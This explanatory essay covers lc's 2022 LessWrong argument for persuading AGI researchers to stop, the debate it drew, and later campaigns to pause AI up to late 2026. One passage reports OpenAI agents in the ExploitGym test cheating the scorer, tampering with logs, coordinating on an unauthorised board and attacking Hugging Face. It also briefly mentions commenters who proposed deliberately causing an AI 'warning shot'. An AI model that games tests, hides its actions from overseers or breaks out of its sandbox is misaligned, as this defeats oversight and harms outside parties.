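# lc's argument for confronting AGI labs and its relation to later campaigns to pause AI

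## What did lc argue in April 2022?

On 5 April 2022 lc, a user of the online forum LessWrong, posted an essay titled "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like". Many of the forum's readers expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, to kill everyone. lc argued that anyone who believes this should be trying to get the researchers who build AGI to stop, and that most of the people who did believe it were not trying. By pessimistic containment lc meant delaying AGI by putting pressure on the people building it. At least one reader wrongly guessed from the title that it meant locking an AI system inside a secure computer.

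LessWrong hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. Readers' votes give each post there a score called karma. People on the site divided work on AI into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and alignment research, which tries to make those systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The same organisation often did both. In early 2022 the leading AGI labs, the organisations trying to build AGI, were OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, two of the biggest AI safety teams worked inside those two companies. It compared this to a world in which Exxon, Shell and Greenpeace all counted as branches of one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Researchers who had quit OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to put safety first, and much of the safety community welcomed it.

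The mood on the forum that week was bleak. On 2 April Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment for many years, announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even put up much of a fight, so people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. The announcement, published around April Fools' Day, was partly a joke, but a clarification that Yudkowsky endorsed confirmed that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership thought humanity's chance of success was very low.

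Yudkowsky measured dignity in the log odds of human survival, which is the logarithm of the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A project that raises the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million earns one bit, roughly half of what a project earns by raising it from one in three to two in three. A project can therefore earn credit even when the chance of survival still rounds to zero. Yudkowsky also guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both saw the danger and backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world about a year later.

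He offered that as a reason not to expect much from persuasion. By lc's reasoning, the same year matters much more, because everybody is alive during it. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022), published the day after lc's essay, disagreed with Yudkowsky for a different reason. Jeffrey Ladish granted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that the task was to raise the log odds of survival, but he found "dying with dignity" a depressing way to think about it. lc objected to how the pessimists were spending their time.

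### The analogy with Israel and Iran

lc began a long way from AI, with Israel's response to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel, as lc described it, judges that a nuclear-armed Iran might well use its weapons against it. One part of the response is defence, including missile interceptors such as the Iron Dome. But Israel is small and its planners are pessimistic about stopping every warhead, so they also work on delay: they get allies to impose sanctions, sabotage facilities and try to persuade Iranian nuclear scientists to defect.

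lc gave three answers to the objection that Iran will get the bomb eventually anyway. Iran might never succeed. If it does, the people now living in Israel may have died by then. And even if it will succeed soon, each day without an Iranian bomb lengthens the life expectancy of every living Israeli. lc mostly dismissed a second objection, that pressure might harden Iran's resolve, on the grounds that discouraging and sabotaging people's work generally slows it and that Iran was already building.

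lc then turned to AGI, which many people on LessWrong thought would be worse than an Iranian bomb, whoever built it. Some of them also thought that existing safety efforts had little or no hope. lc saw no good reason to think that building nuclear weapons takes more rare genius than building AGI, so if governments had slowed a weapons programme partly by putting pressure on its scientists, the same approach should work to some extent on AI researchers. lc argued that the more pessimistic people are about alignment, the more time they should spend slowing AGI down. In the comparison with Israel, alignment research corresponds to defence, which Israel maintains while also trying to slow Iran's programme. lc likewise wanted pressure on researchers "in addition to" alignment work, and said in the comments that people able to do alignment research should carry on with it.

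lc's analogy with Israel's campaign covers only the logic of buying time and one method, persuading the experts to leave. The campaign has also included bombing and sabotage, as commenters were quick to point out, while lc asked for outreach and nonviolent resistance. Many commenters doubted that persuasion would work without the other methods and without a state behind it.

lc's real target was the silence around the idea. People who had given their whole lives to preventing an AI catastrophe, lc wrote, spent little time on outreach or nonviolent resistance aimed at DeepMind's researchers, and lc had learned informally that this sort of thinking was "quasi-taboo". An early commenter quoted the sentence with the plain word "taboo". Others objected that they had discussed the idea for years, and lc conceded that the word was wrong and that "weird resistance" was closer to it. Several readers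 nonetheless recognised the inhibition in themselves. lc's own guess was that people thought such strategies infeasible or too risky. To give critics something specific to attack, lc described one attempt.

### The conversation at EleutherAI

EleutherAI was a nonprofit collective whose main goal was to release large language models like those OpenAI kept to itself. It also published some capabilities research. lc thought its conduct before 2022 had probably done more damage than OpenAI's. When lc joined its server on Discord, a chat service, lc found that the members knew the arguments about AGI risk, agreed with them, and shared the forum's in-jokes. lc believed they had learned not to see themselves as doing anything bad.

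lc went into the server's alignment channel and told them, in effect, that they seemed to be hastening everyone's death. The members replied with a post they kept for such occasions. lc said that it made no sense, and explained the reasoning about timelines, the estimates of how long it will take until AGI arrives: a later date keeps everyone alive longer. A polite argument followed with Leo Gao and a couple of other members, and lasted about an hour. By the end some of them had conceded, sincerely as far as lc could tell, that it had been bad to publish a blog post on rotary embeddings, a technique for representing the order of words inside a language model. Some also admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing exciting work however dangerous it was.

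Soon afterwards EleutherAI began trying to use its models for alignment research. lc had "no idea" whether the conversation had helped in the long run, though lc's sense was that it had. The evidence is thin, because the account is lc's own and EleutherAI might have taken these steps anyway, since its standard post had already alluded to them. Its members also accepted lc's premises before lc arrived. Most researchers at DeepMind did not, and lc agreed in the comments that outreach there would need a different approach. lc even wondered whether EleutherAI's research had ever brought AGI closer, and if it had not, persuading the whole group to stop would not have delayed AGI.

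The episode does show that a stranger could raise the subject bluntly with capabilities researchers and get an hour of civil argument and a few concessions. lc wanted an institution to continue this work. It could talk to the same people more than once, compare approaches by experiment, and employ people to assess whether a given line of research was dangerous. With enough money, it could also help researchers who knew no other work find new careers. lc saw another advantage in approaching the labs directly, because public warnings about AGI might attract newcomers who want its power, whereas people at DeepMind and OpenAI are already building it. lc did not have the "gumption" to found such an institution and begged readers to do it, especially those who wanted to be alignment researchers but felt they were not clever enough. lc offered to help in spare time.

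### What an hour of delay is worth

lc wrote that every hour without the catastrophe is an hour that billions of people go on living, but did not put a figure on it. The sum is short. Eight billion people living one more hour makes 8 billion person-hours. A year has about 8,766 hours, so the hour is worth about 913,000 person-years, or more than 11,000 lives of eighty years each. A day comes to about 22 million person-years. The year that Yudkowsky expected to pass before Facebook finished the job comes to 8 billion.

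These numbers make almost any effort look worthwhile, and they rest on two strong premises: that AGI will almost certainly kill everyone, and that people lose nothing by waiting for it. Suppose instead that AGI kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise goes well, and write *C* for the person-years that the world forgoes when a good AGI arrives an hour late. The expected gain from an hour's delay is then

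*p* × 913,000 − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

At *p* = 99%, the delay is worthwhile unless *C* exceeds about 90 million. The limit falls to 913,000 at 50% and to about 101,000 at 10%.

Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 6,800 an hour. If a good AGI would have saved all of them and given each another 40 years, *C* is about 270,000, and delay is worthwhile whenever the risk of extinction is above 23%. If it would have given each of them a thousand years, *C* is 6.8 million and the threshold rises to 88%. Someone who puts the risk at 95% can accept lc's conclusion under either assumption, but for someone at 50% it depends on how much good they think a good AGI would do. One commenter did not accept lc's conclusion on similar grounds, expecting most plausible futures to fall somewhere between paradise and ruin.

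The formula also treats *p* as fixed. That makes sense if alignment is hopeless, but lc did not rely on hopelessness alone. In the comments, lc also defended delay as a way to hold off AGI until researchers understand how to make it benevolent. On that view, lowering the risk of extinction matters more than the hour itself. The 8 billion people now alive have perhaps 40 years left each, or about 320 billion person-years. A delay that cuts the risk of extinction by three in a million therefore saves about as many person-years as the hour does directly, even without counting people not yet born. But if pressure on the more careful labs handed the lead to less careful ones, a rise in risk of three in a million would cancel the benefit of the hour.

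### The reception, and the usual summary

The essay was far more popular than one would expect if its subject were taboo. In April 2025 it had 679 points, the third-highest score of any LessWrong post from 2022. Only Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal (929) and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's response to it (898) scored higher. "Death With Dignity" had 354, and Katja Grace's essay that December on slowing AI down had 551. Votes are an imperfect measure of agreement, since people also vote for what they want others to read. Still, one commenter reasonably inferred from the score that the apparent consensus against confronting researchers might have consisted largely of people who thought everyone else opposed it. Three days after lc's essay, another user posted about convincing every capabilities researcher.

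In the essay, lc attacked the reluctance to confront researchers but did not condemn all work at labs. lc did not write that the safety community was wrong to befriend and staff the labs, though people often sum up the essay that way. lc was harsh about capabilities research, writing that from the pessimist's point of view, the people at DeepMind and OpenAI are doing the worst thing in the world. But lc did not call for shunning them, and lc's own attempt at confrontation was a friendly argument in their chat room. In a reply, lc said that outreach should not push people doing genuine alignment work out of DeepMind.

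The summary better fits *agrippa's shortform*, an earlier post that a commenter linked to under lc's essay. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. In it, agrippa asked whether the community's norms really required everyone to treat capabilities work as normal. agrippa saw a strong case for ostracising the people who do it, as one might ostracise a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and partly blamed the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for advertising ordinary jobs at OpenAI. Readers could easily confuse this argument about friendship and staffing with lc's, because both start from the sense that people who expected a catastrophe were oddly polite to those they thought were causing it.

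lc did not make the broader argument in early 2025 either, though several comments from those months in *All of lc's Comments + Replies* touched on AI. lc called it ridiculous to suppose that AI systems wanting the land under human cities would negotiate a treaty instead of killing people. lc also agreed with a user who expected a superintelligent AI to domesticate humanity rather than exterminate it, a bad outcome that a count of person-years would miss. When new OpenAI models took the top places on MASK, a test of honesty, lc found it "a little suspicious" and wondered whether OpenAI had tuned them on similar tasks, but hoped that the scores reflected real progress in alignment. That response is more open to alignment work at a lab than the usual summary would suggest. None of these comments deals with befriending or staffing the labs, and no statement by lc on either question is known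 from later in 2025 or from 2026.

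## Could pressure on researchers delay AGI?

lc had described the EleutherAI conversation so that critics would have a real case to pick apart, and they did. The essay has drawn 138 comments, by the count in LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, an index of the forum's posts on the subject. Many commenters accepted that a delay would be worth having if AGI was going to kill everyone. They doubted that talking to researchers would produce one.

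### Arguing with people who do not already agree

The top comment came from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher. He imagined an alarmed stranger cursing a capabilities researcher for hastening the apocalypse. The researcher tells the stranger to go away, and when somebody later brings a better argument, the researcher thinks they have heard it before and that it was stupid. Byrnes therefore considered a bad approach worse than none. He might have used a magic wand to make the top researchers stop, at least until alignment research had got further, but he thought sending people to tell them to stop was very different. He preferred good teaching, gentle argument when the subject comes up, and research that makes the case for doom more rigorous, if the case is right. He added that some reasonable people had followed all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10%.

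Byrnes guessed that lc could be blunt at EleutherAI because its members already believed in the danger. lc agreed and accepted that other labs would need a different approach. This considerably limits where the essay's argument applies, since most researchers at the labs where a delay would matter did not share that belief.

Even researchers who believe AI is dangerous may keep working on it. In a later discussion on LessWrong, an OpenAI employee called dangerous superintelligent AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, but felt good about accelerating capabilities at OpenAI. The employee thought the odds of such an AI killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny, so anyone trying to persuade them to quit would have to argue that the danger is closer than that.

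Some readers thought Byrnes's advice was too timid. One saw it as an example of an unwritten rule among effective altruists against making enemies of powerful groups. A later post, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, roughly sided with Byrnes and pointed to the harm that enmity can do. A reply pointed out that enmity need not be mutual, and that a side which refuses to see an opponent as an enemy may do worse as a result. That seems a fair point about a company lobbying against regulation, but it matters less in a chat room, where the researcher can leave.

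One commenter had argued for years against antagonising the industry, but later changed position. The old argument compared AGI with climate change. Governments struggle to limit emissions even though climate scientists almost all agree that they are harmful. AGI had no equivalent of climatology, so it was as if the only recognised experts on fossil fuels were petroleum engineers and executives. If campaigners could convince the AI industry itself, they would be in a stronger position than the climate movement, but they would lose that chance by calling for bans too early.

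The commenter changed their mind for two reasons. Their median estimate for the arrival of AGI had dropped from about 2040 to about 2030, which left less time for patient persuasion. They had also come to doubt their earlier assumption that a ban would get easier as AGI approached because demonstrations and warning shots (harmful events blamed on AI that fall short of catastrophe) would alert people to the danger. They now thought lc's idea was good, but wanted a well-coordinated group to carry it out after a lot of planning, since a single rash volunteer could ruin the effort for everyone.

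### Iran again

lc had brushed aside the worry that pressure would harden Iran's resolve. A commenter answered with the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist whose game-theoretic models predict that sanctions destroy the opposition inside Iran to building a bomb. If labs react in the same way, outside pressure would silence the employees who already had doubts, and lc's plan depends on those employees.

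In *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes*, Bateman and Acton (2026) discussed the aftermath of a second war that the United States and Israel had fought over Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's uranium stockpile lay intact in tunnels too deep to reach, and Tehran had gained leverage in negotiations. Acton, a physicist who has long studied the programme, put the odds of an Iranian bomb within three years at 50%. A critic of lc could reasonably call that a failure of pressure. It looks better by lc's own measure, which counted every day without a bomb as a gain, because Iran still had none four years after the essay. But nobody can say how much of that time came from persuading scientists, the only part of the campaign that lc proposed to copy, and how much came from bombing and sabotage.

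The comparison also worried readers because Israel has allegedly killed nuclear scientists. One commenter pleaded with readers not to harm AI researchers, saying violence would spread misery and probably achieve nothing they would think good. lc had asked only for outreach and nonviolent resistance. Byrnes also opposed sabotage, because he thought the people it attracts are almost never the ones a movement against AGI risk should want. Since these warnings, there have been attacks and threats linked to anti-AI activism.

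### Does the work depend on particular people?

Iran has a limited supply of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, but one commenter argued that AI development has no such limits. The commenter called it "a robust, agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues no matter who drops out, and said that researchers in neighbouring fields could retrain, other labs would hire anyone who left, and there would always be more GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Another commenter listed organisations working on AI, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Tencent, the Russian bank Sberbank, the US National Security Agency and thousands of startups.

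lc replied that none of these supplies was unlimited, and that people were the scarcest. Few could do the leading work, and lc thought the second-tier labs were an order of magnitude less effective than DeepMind for that reason. lc doubted that the Manhattan Project could have replaced Oppenheimer or von Neumann without losing time if they had learned that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nor did lc think that the market was driving the research. Publishing papers was mostly wasted money from a shareholder's point of view, so the funding depended on the enthusiasm of a few executives, which might fade if many employees left on ethical grounds. lc also wanted researchers to leave this kind of work altogether, or turn their labs to something else, so a resignation followed by a job at a rival would not count as a success.

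The argument about money was weak even in 2022. A commenter pointed out that DeepMind's AI had cut the cooling bill at Google's data centres by 40%, and asked why Google would keep paying DeepMind's researchers if they stopped producing things like that. Now that more than a billion people use AI, the argument no longer holds. The point about scarce talent has held up better, and it suggests that labs could be slowed without confrontation by hiring away their most productive researchers to work on something less dangerous. But this point has also weakened, because AI systems now write most of the leading labs' code and do a growing share of their research. A lab probably loses less when a researcher resigns than it did when lc was writing.

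### When delay stops working

In the same exchange, lc said that delaying tactics would probably stop working once few secrets remained, or once it was common knowledge that $1–10 billion would be enough to build AGI, because DeepMind would then have nothing left to publish that brought AGI closer. lc expected AGI to come from both more computing power, which lc thought nobody could really control, and insights from the top labs, which lc thought persuasion could affect. lc wrote that "we're doomed" if computing power ever became the only thing holding AGI back.

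Much of the recent growth in model capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing. A rough calculation shows why this matters for lc's condition. If a lab can train a frontier model with 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, the training would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That excludes salaries and earlier experiments, and nobody knows what AGI would cost. Still, if a lab can train a frontier model for much less than $1 billion, its rivals are held back less by the price of the training run than by not knowing how to do it as well. This is close to what lc believed in 2022, and it means that the people who have that knowledge still matter.

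But better methods also make AGI cheaper for everyone who learns them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a project that needs $100 billion of computing today would need less than $3 billion in two years, well inside the range lc named. Outreach slows this decline only if it reaches the people finding the improvements. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on chips might delay AGI more than a round of resignations would. One commenter had already suggested limiting how many GPUs anyone could buy.

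The spread of open-weight models is a bigger problem for lc's plan. Anyone can download and run such a model, and persuading researchers can't undo its release. The best ones are Chinese and trail the strongest public models by some months. If their developers discover methods for themselves, AGI might arrive only some months later even if every researcher at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic resigned tomorrow. If they rely on learning from the leading labs' papers and models, they would slow down as well, and the delay could be much longer.

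Even a six-month delay would add 4 billion person-years of life if AGI is going to kill everyone. But people now alive have about 320 billion person-years left, so a rise of 1.25 percentage points in the risk of extinction would cancel that gain. Someone who thinks the labs behind the leaders are much less careful could easily expect a rise of that size.

### A disaster with someone to blame

Besides persuasion, a major disaster might stop the labs. In June 2022 lc posted *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a reply to a gloomy argument from the writer David Chapman and others. They had argued that governments would shrug off an AI disaster, just as they had more or less stopped worrying about pandemics after Covid, which killed millions of people and cost the world more than a year of economic output.

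lc thought the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was a better guide. Nuclear scientists had told activists that a meltdown was impossible. Then one happened, and although it did not conclusively kill anybody, the activists won regulation so strict that new plants in the United States became uneconomic. lc put the difference down to blame. A pandemic is a natural event, while a meltdown gives the public and the press a company and an industry to punish. If the press could pin millions of deaths on an AI lab, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research. The response would resemble the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, including "a war in the wrong country", but it would be large.

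In the comments, lc sketched how this might happen. A large technology company would release an agent good enough for wargames but not for inventive AI research. People would install it in household devices, infrastructure and weapons, and a group of agents would then openly attack people, killing a great many. lc did not expect this, because an AI capable of such a disaster could probably kill everyone.

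Several readers doubted that blame would be so clear. One noted that Covid may have come from a laboratory and that years of argument had not settled the question. Another thought that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation but a small one would not, and that small ones were more likely. Others expected that research would move abroad or become secret, or that Congress would accidentally outlaw useful safety work. lc conceded that banning work similar to what had caused the accident might delay AGI only briefly.

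Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought that lc's title was too confident. In his view, a warning shot might lengthen timelines or shorten them, and nobody knew which. He was more confident that it would not get a civilisation that was failing badly at alignment to handle it well, unless that civilisation was already close to success. The most useful warning shot he could picture, though he did not expect it, was an accident with much narrower AI, decades before AGI, that made it respectable for technical people to discuss frightening outcomes and perhaps slowed progress by five years. He was more hopeful about something like an excellent alignment podcast that became popular with AI researchers and changed how they talked at work, an idea closer to lc's April essay than to the June one.

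Bensinger also strongly advised against trying to cause a warning shot. One commenter on lc's April essay had already proposed using an AI model to do enough harm to get the world's attention, and another admitted to having thought the same for about two years.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents accidentally provided a much smaller case. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox, which was meant to keep it isolated. According to Hjalmar Wijk's summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, the agents worked out a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them helped one another on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform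 for sharing AI models.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The agents were plainly OpenAI's, so there was a company to blame, as lc's argument requires. Research did not stop, and OpenAI was still releasing more capable models that autumn. This does not refute lc's prediction, which was about millions of deaths. But Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone either, so the death toll cannot fully explain why research continued. Another reason may be that, as a commenter said in 2022, the nuclear industry already faced a large, organised opposition when the accident happened.

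Governments have also reacted to AI without waiting for a disaster. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* called Anthropic's Mythos model, which could disrupt power grids and banks, a "warning shot" and mentioned reports that the White House might review new models before their release. An executive order in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, called for a voluntary version of such a review. An alarming event also does not necessarily settle the underlying disagreements. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz traced most sincere disagreements about AI policy to how fast people expect AI to progress, and the Hugging Face break-in might not change anyone's expectations.

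## How does lc's stance compare with later calls to slow or pause AI?

lc wanted someone to approach AI researchers directly and persuade them to stop. Most of the campaigns that followed addressed lab executives, governments or the public instead. They also disagreed about what to ask for, with some wanting a six-month break and others a permanent ban.

### Katja Grace's argument

The longest early defence of slowing AI came on 22 December, eight months after lc's essay. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people who feared extinction had dismissed the idea and then avoided thinking about it. She said they had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and, when that proved too hard, still thought it delusional to ask other people not to build a dangerous one. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research,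 though her first guess was "probably". She mainly objected to the double standard of meeting huge obstacles in alignment with huge efforts but taking the obstacles to slowing AI as a reason to give up.

Many people assumed that somebody would eventually build any valuable technology, but Grace listed several that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. The closest precedent for lc's argument is recombinant DNA research, because the biologists themselves organised a moratorium and then agreed to rule out certain experiments. But that moratorium lasted less than a year, and the field had hardly any industry to lose.

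She also doubted that AI development was an arms race. In her model of an arms race, two players each choose whether to build. A player loses one unit by building but takes ten from the other by building alone, so each does better by building, whether or not the other builds. Grace then added a 50% chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case both lose ten units. A player who builds alone now expects to lose one unit, but would lose nothing if neither built. If the other player builds, a player loses six units on average by also building and ten by holding back. Each player therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

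The same payoffs apply to any probability of destruction *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, and building alongside a rival is worth −1 − 10*p*. A player should always build if *p* is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and match the rival in between. The payoffs are invented, as Grace stressed, but they help explain why lc's argument appealed mainly to extreme pessimists. Someone who puts the risk at 95% has no reason to race, while someone at 60% wants both sides to stop but would rather build than stop alone.

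Grace also made a spreadsheet with more realistic assumptions. In one case, unaligned AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spent everything on capabilities, and half the value of a player's safety work carried over to the rival. The player did best by putting everything into safety, even though these conditions seemed to favor racing, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of winning. Other plausible settings gave other answers, and Grace claimed only that nobody should take the case for racing as obvious.

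Her list of ways to slow AI included the one lc proposed. She suggested convincing researchers to stop advancing AI, and organising those who think their work might kill everyone to stop together. She also suggested limiting the supply of chips, changing how journals publish research and warning the public. She guessed that convincing the ten most important lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but said she had little evidence for this.

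Grace stressed what people could do with the extra time, while lc mostly valued the extra hours of life themselves. She argued that a delay could be worth a lot if people spent even a tiny part of an extra year on safety research or diplomacy. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on doom being nearly certain.

Byrnes had warned lc's readers against antagonising researchers. He had also argued that attempts at regulation would fail and make researchers see the safety community as enemies. Grace quoted him and disagreed. The median estimate in a survey of machine-learning researchers was a 5–10% chance that AI destroys humanity, so she thought many of them had their own reasons to want caution. She accepted that labs might punish people who pushed for caution, but refused to call pushing for it a betrayal.

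### Could a delay make things worse?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought a delay would build up an "overhang" of unused computing power and more efficient algorithms, making it easier for a later misaligned AI to take over. If chips keep improving while labs hold back, the first lab to resume can make a bigger jump, and people have less time to notice problems. Shah also expected restrictions to fall hardest on careful companies. A rule aimed at AGI companies might bind the ones with safety teams and miss those that said they were only building powerful tools.

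*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, sets two conditions for a jump. First, the restriction has to end suddenly or somebody has to evade it. Second, progress has to be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the restriction. A government could avoid much of the problem by lifting its limits gradually.

The effect of a pause also depends on what stops. If it covers only large training runs, researchers can keep improving algorithms. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, six months would make the same chips about 2.4 times as effective. If the researchers themselves stopped, as lc wanted, fewer ideas would accumulate, although chipmakers would continue their work. But lc's plan does worse on Shah's second point, because the researchers easiest to persuade are probably the careful ones.

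Another reader of Grace's essay thought the lack of good ideas, and of people to carry them out, was a bigger problem for AI safety than the speed of AI development. In that case, a delay would help only if somebody used it to produce those ideas.

### Six months, or indefinitely

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, according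 to Aguirre (2024) in *The Pause Letter*, but the labs did not pause.

The letter asked much less of researchers than lc did. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use. A researcher at OpenAI could have complied by working on smaller models until the autumn and then returning to large ones, while lc wanted that researcher to give up capabilities research. But a pause that includes every key developer would not give less careful developers the lead, as lc's plan might. The institute's 2025 statement goes further than the letter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement has 134,015 signatures by the institute's count.

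Yudkowsky thought the 2023 letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved, which addresses part of Shah's objection. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike, even if it was in a country outside the agreement and the strike carried some risk of nuclear war.

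Some readers took this as a call for violence. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky replied that he meant lawful force by states and was not proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first. Like lc, he looked to Israel for a precedent, citing its 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Unlike lc, he thought force might be necessary, because he had little faith in persuasion. He wrote that many researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because they thought others would go on without them. He wanted the rest of humanity to step in. After twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, he found a little hope in outsiders who heard about it for the first time and said that maybe nobody should build AGI. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

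### PauseAI and the marches

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. It tells its volunteers to stay peaceful and within the law, and much of its work is ordinary lobbying. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of one of its gatherings, describes sign-making, lobbying practice and local organisers who kept going back to their representatives. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that at another event Brando Benifei, a main architect of the European Union's AI Act, argued that the Act's code of practice could be extended to AI systems that companies use internally.

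At its marches, PauseAI has asked for less than a treaty. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to Google's and Meta's, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. They wanted each company's chief executive to support a pause "in principle", meaning that the executive would back one if every other developer also stopped and independent auditors checked. In its invitation, PauseAI considered one of three executives already persuaded, evidently Google DeepMind's, and thought the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic needed only "a bit more pressure".

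A separate group, Stop the AI Race, made nearly the same demand in San Francisco on 11 July. The writer Robin Sloan joined the march because he admired the demand's elegance, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). The demand suits the middle range of Grace's game, where each player wants to stop only if the others do. An executive also risks very little by agreeing to it, because the promise has no effect until every rival makes the same one. lc, by contrast, asked researchers to stop regardless of what their rivals did.

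Turnout has grown, but unevenly. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported that the July march drew hundreds of people past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at a Stop the AI Race rally outside a technology conference. PauseAI marched in London again on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, estimated the crowd at around 1,000, while Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds.

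PauseAI UK claims that its protests double in size every seven months, and imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open talks on a global pause. At that rate, 300 marchers in February would become about 710 by late November, which fits either report, but a march would not reach a million people until the end of 2032. Some forecasters expect AI to surpass human experts years before then, and a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* made a similar point.

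The crowds have grown partly because the movement has taken on more causes. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told marchers in February, "We do not agree on everything," then listed safety, labour, art and democracy among their concerns. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, held across the United States on 20 October, included a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered that day's rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, where protesters also wanted Congress to regulate AI. On 5 December hundreds marched to Downing Street with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, which wanted to halt the expansion of data centres.

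A LessWrong reviewer of Grace's essay had worried about such alliances. The reviewer thought that complaints about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation would justify opposing a great deal of useful technology, and found it hard to stay in a coalition without absorbing its beliefs. lc's appeal to researchers cited only the risk of extinction. This argument is narrower, but a researcher who accepts it knows clearly what to stop doing.

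### Stop AI, threats and attacks

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, is separate from both PauseAI and Stop the AI Race. It wants a permanent ban, and its members openly break the law by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, expecting arrest. Their blockades are a form of the "nonviolent resistance" that lc asked for, but they also risk the backlash that Byrnes had warned about.

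In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to someone formerly associated with Stop AI. In April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with a firebomb. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence. Neither incident has any known connection with lc, but both make lc's approach harder to carry out, because labs that fear attacks have good reason to keep strangers with strong views about extinction away from their staff.

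### A proposal from OpenAI's leaders

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would move over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

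This is closer to a conditional pause than anything OpenAI's leaders had offered in 2023, but it does not meet the marchers' demand. Labs could keep advancing until they reached a limit, and nobody has agreed on the limits. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If labs can game the measure, a limit based on it would delay them very little.

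| Who | Addressed to | Request | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| lc, April 2022 | Researchers at AGI labs | Stop capabilities research | Conversation, nonviolent resistance |
| Grace, December 2022 | People worried about AI risk | Consider slowing AI | Many, from persuasion to chip limits |
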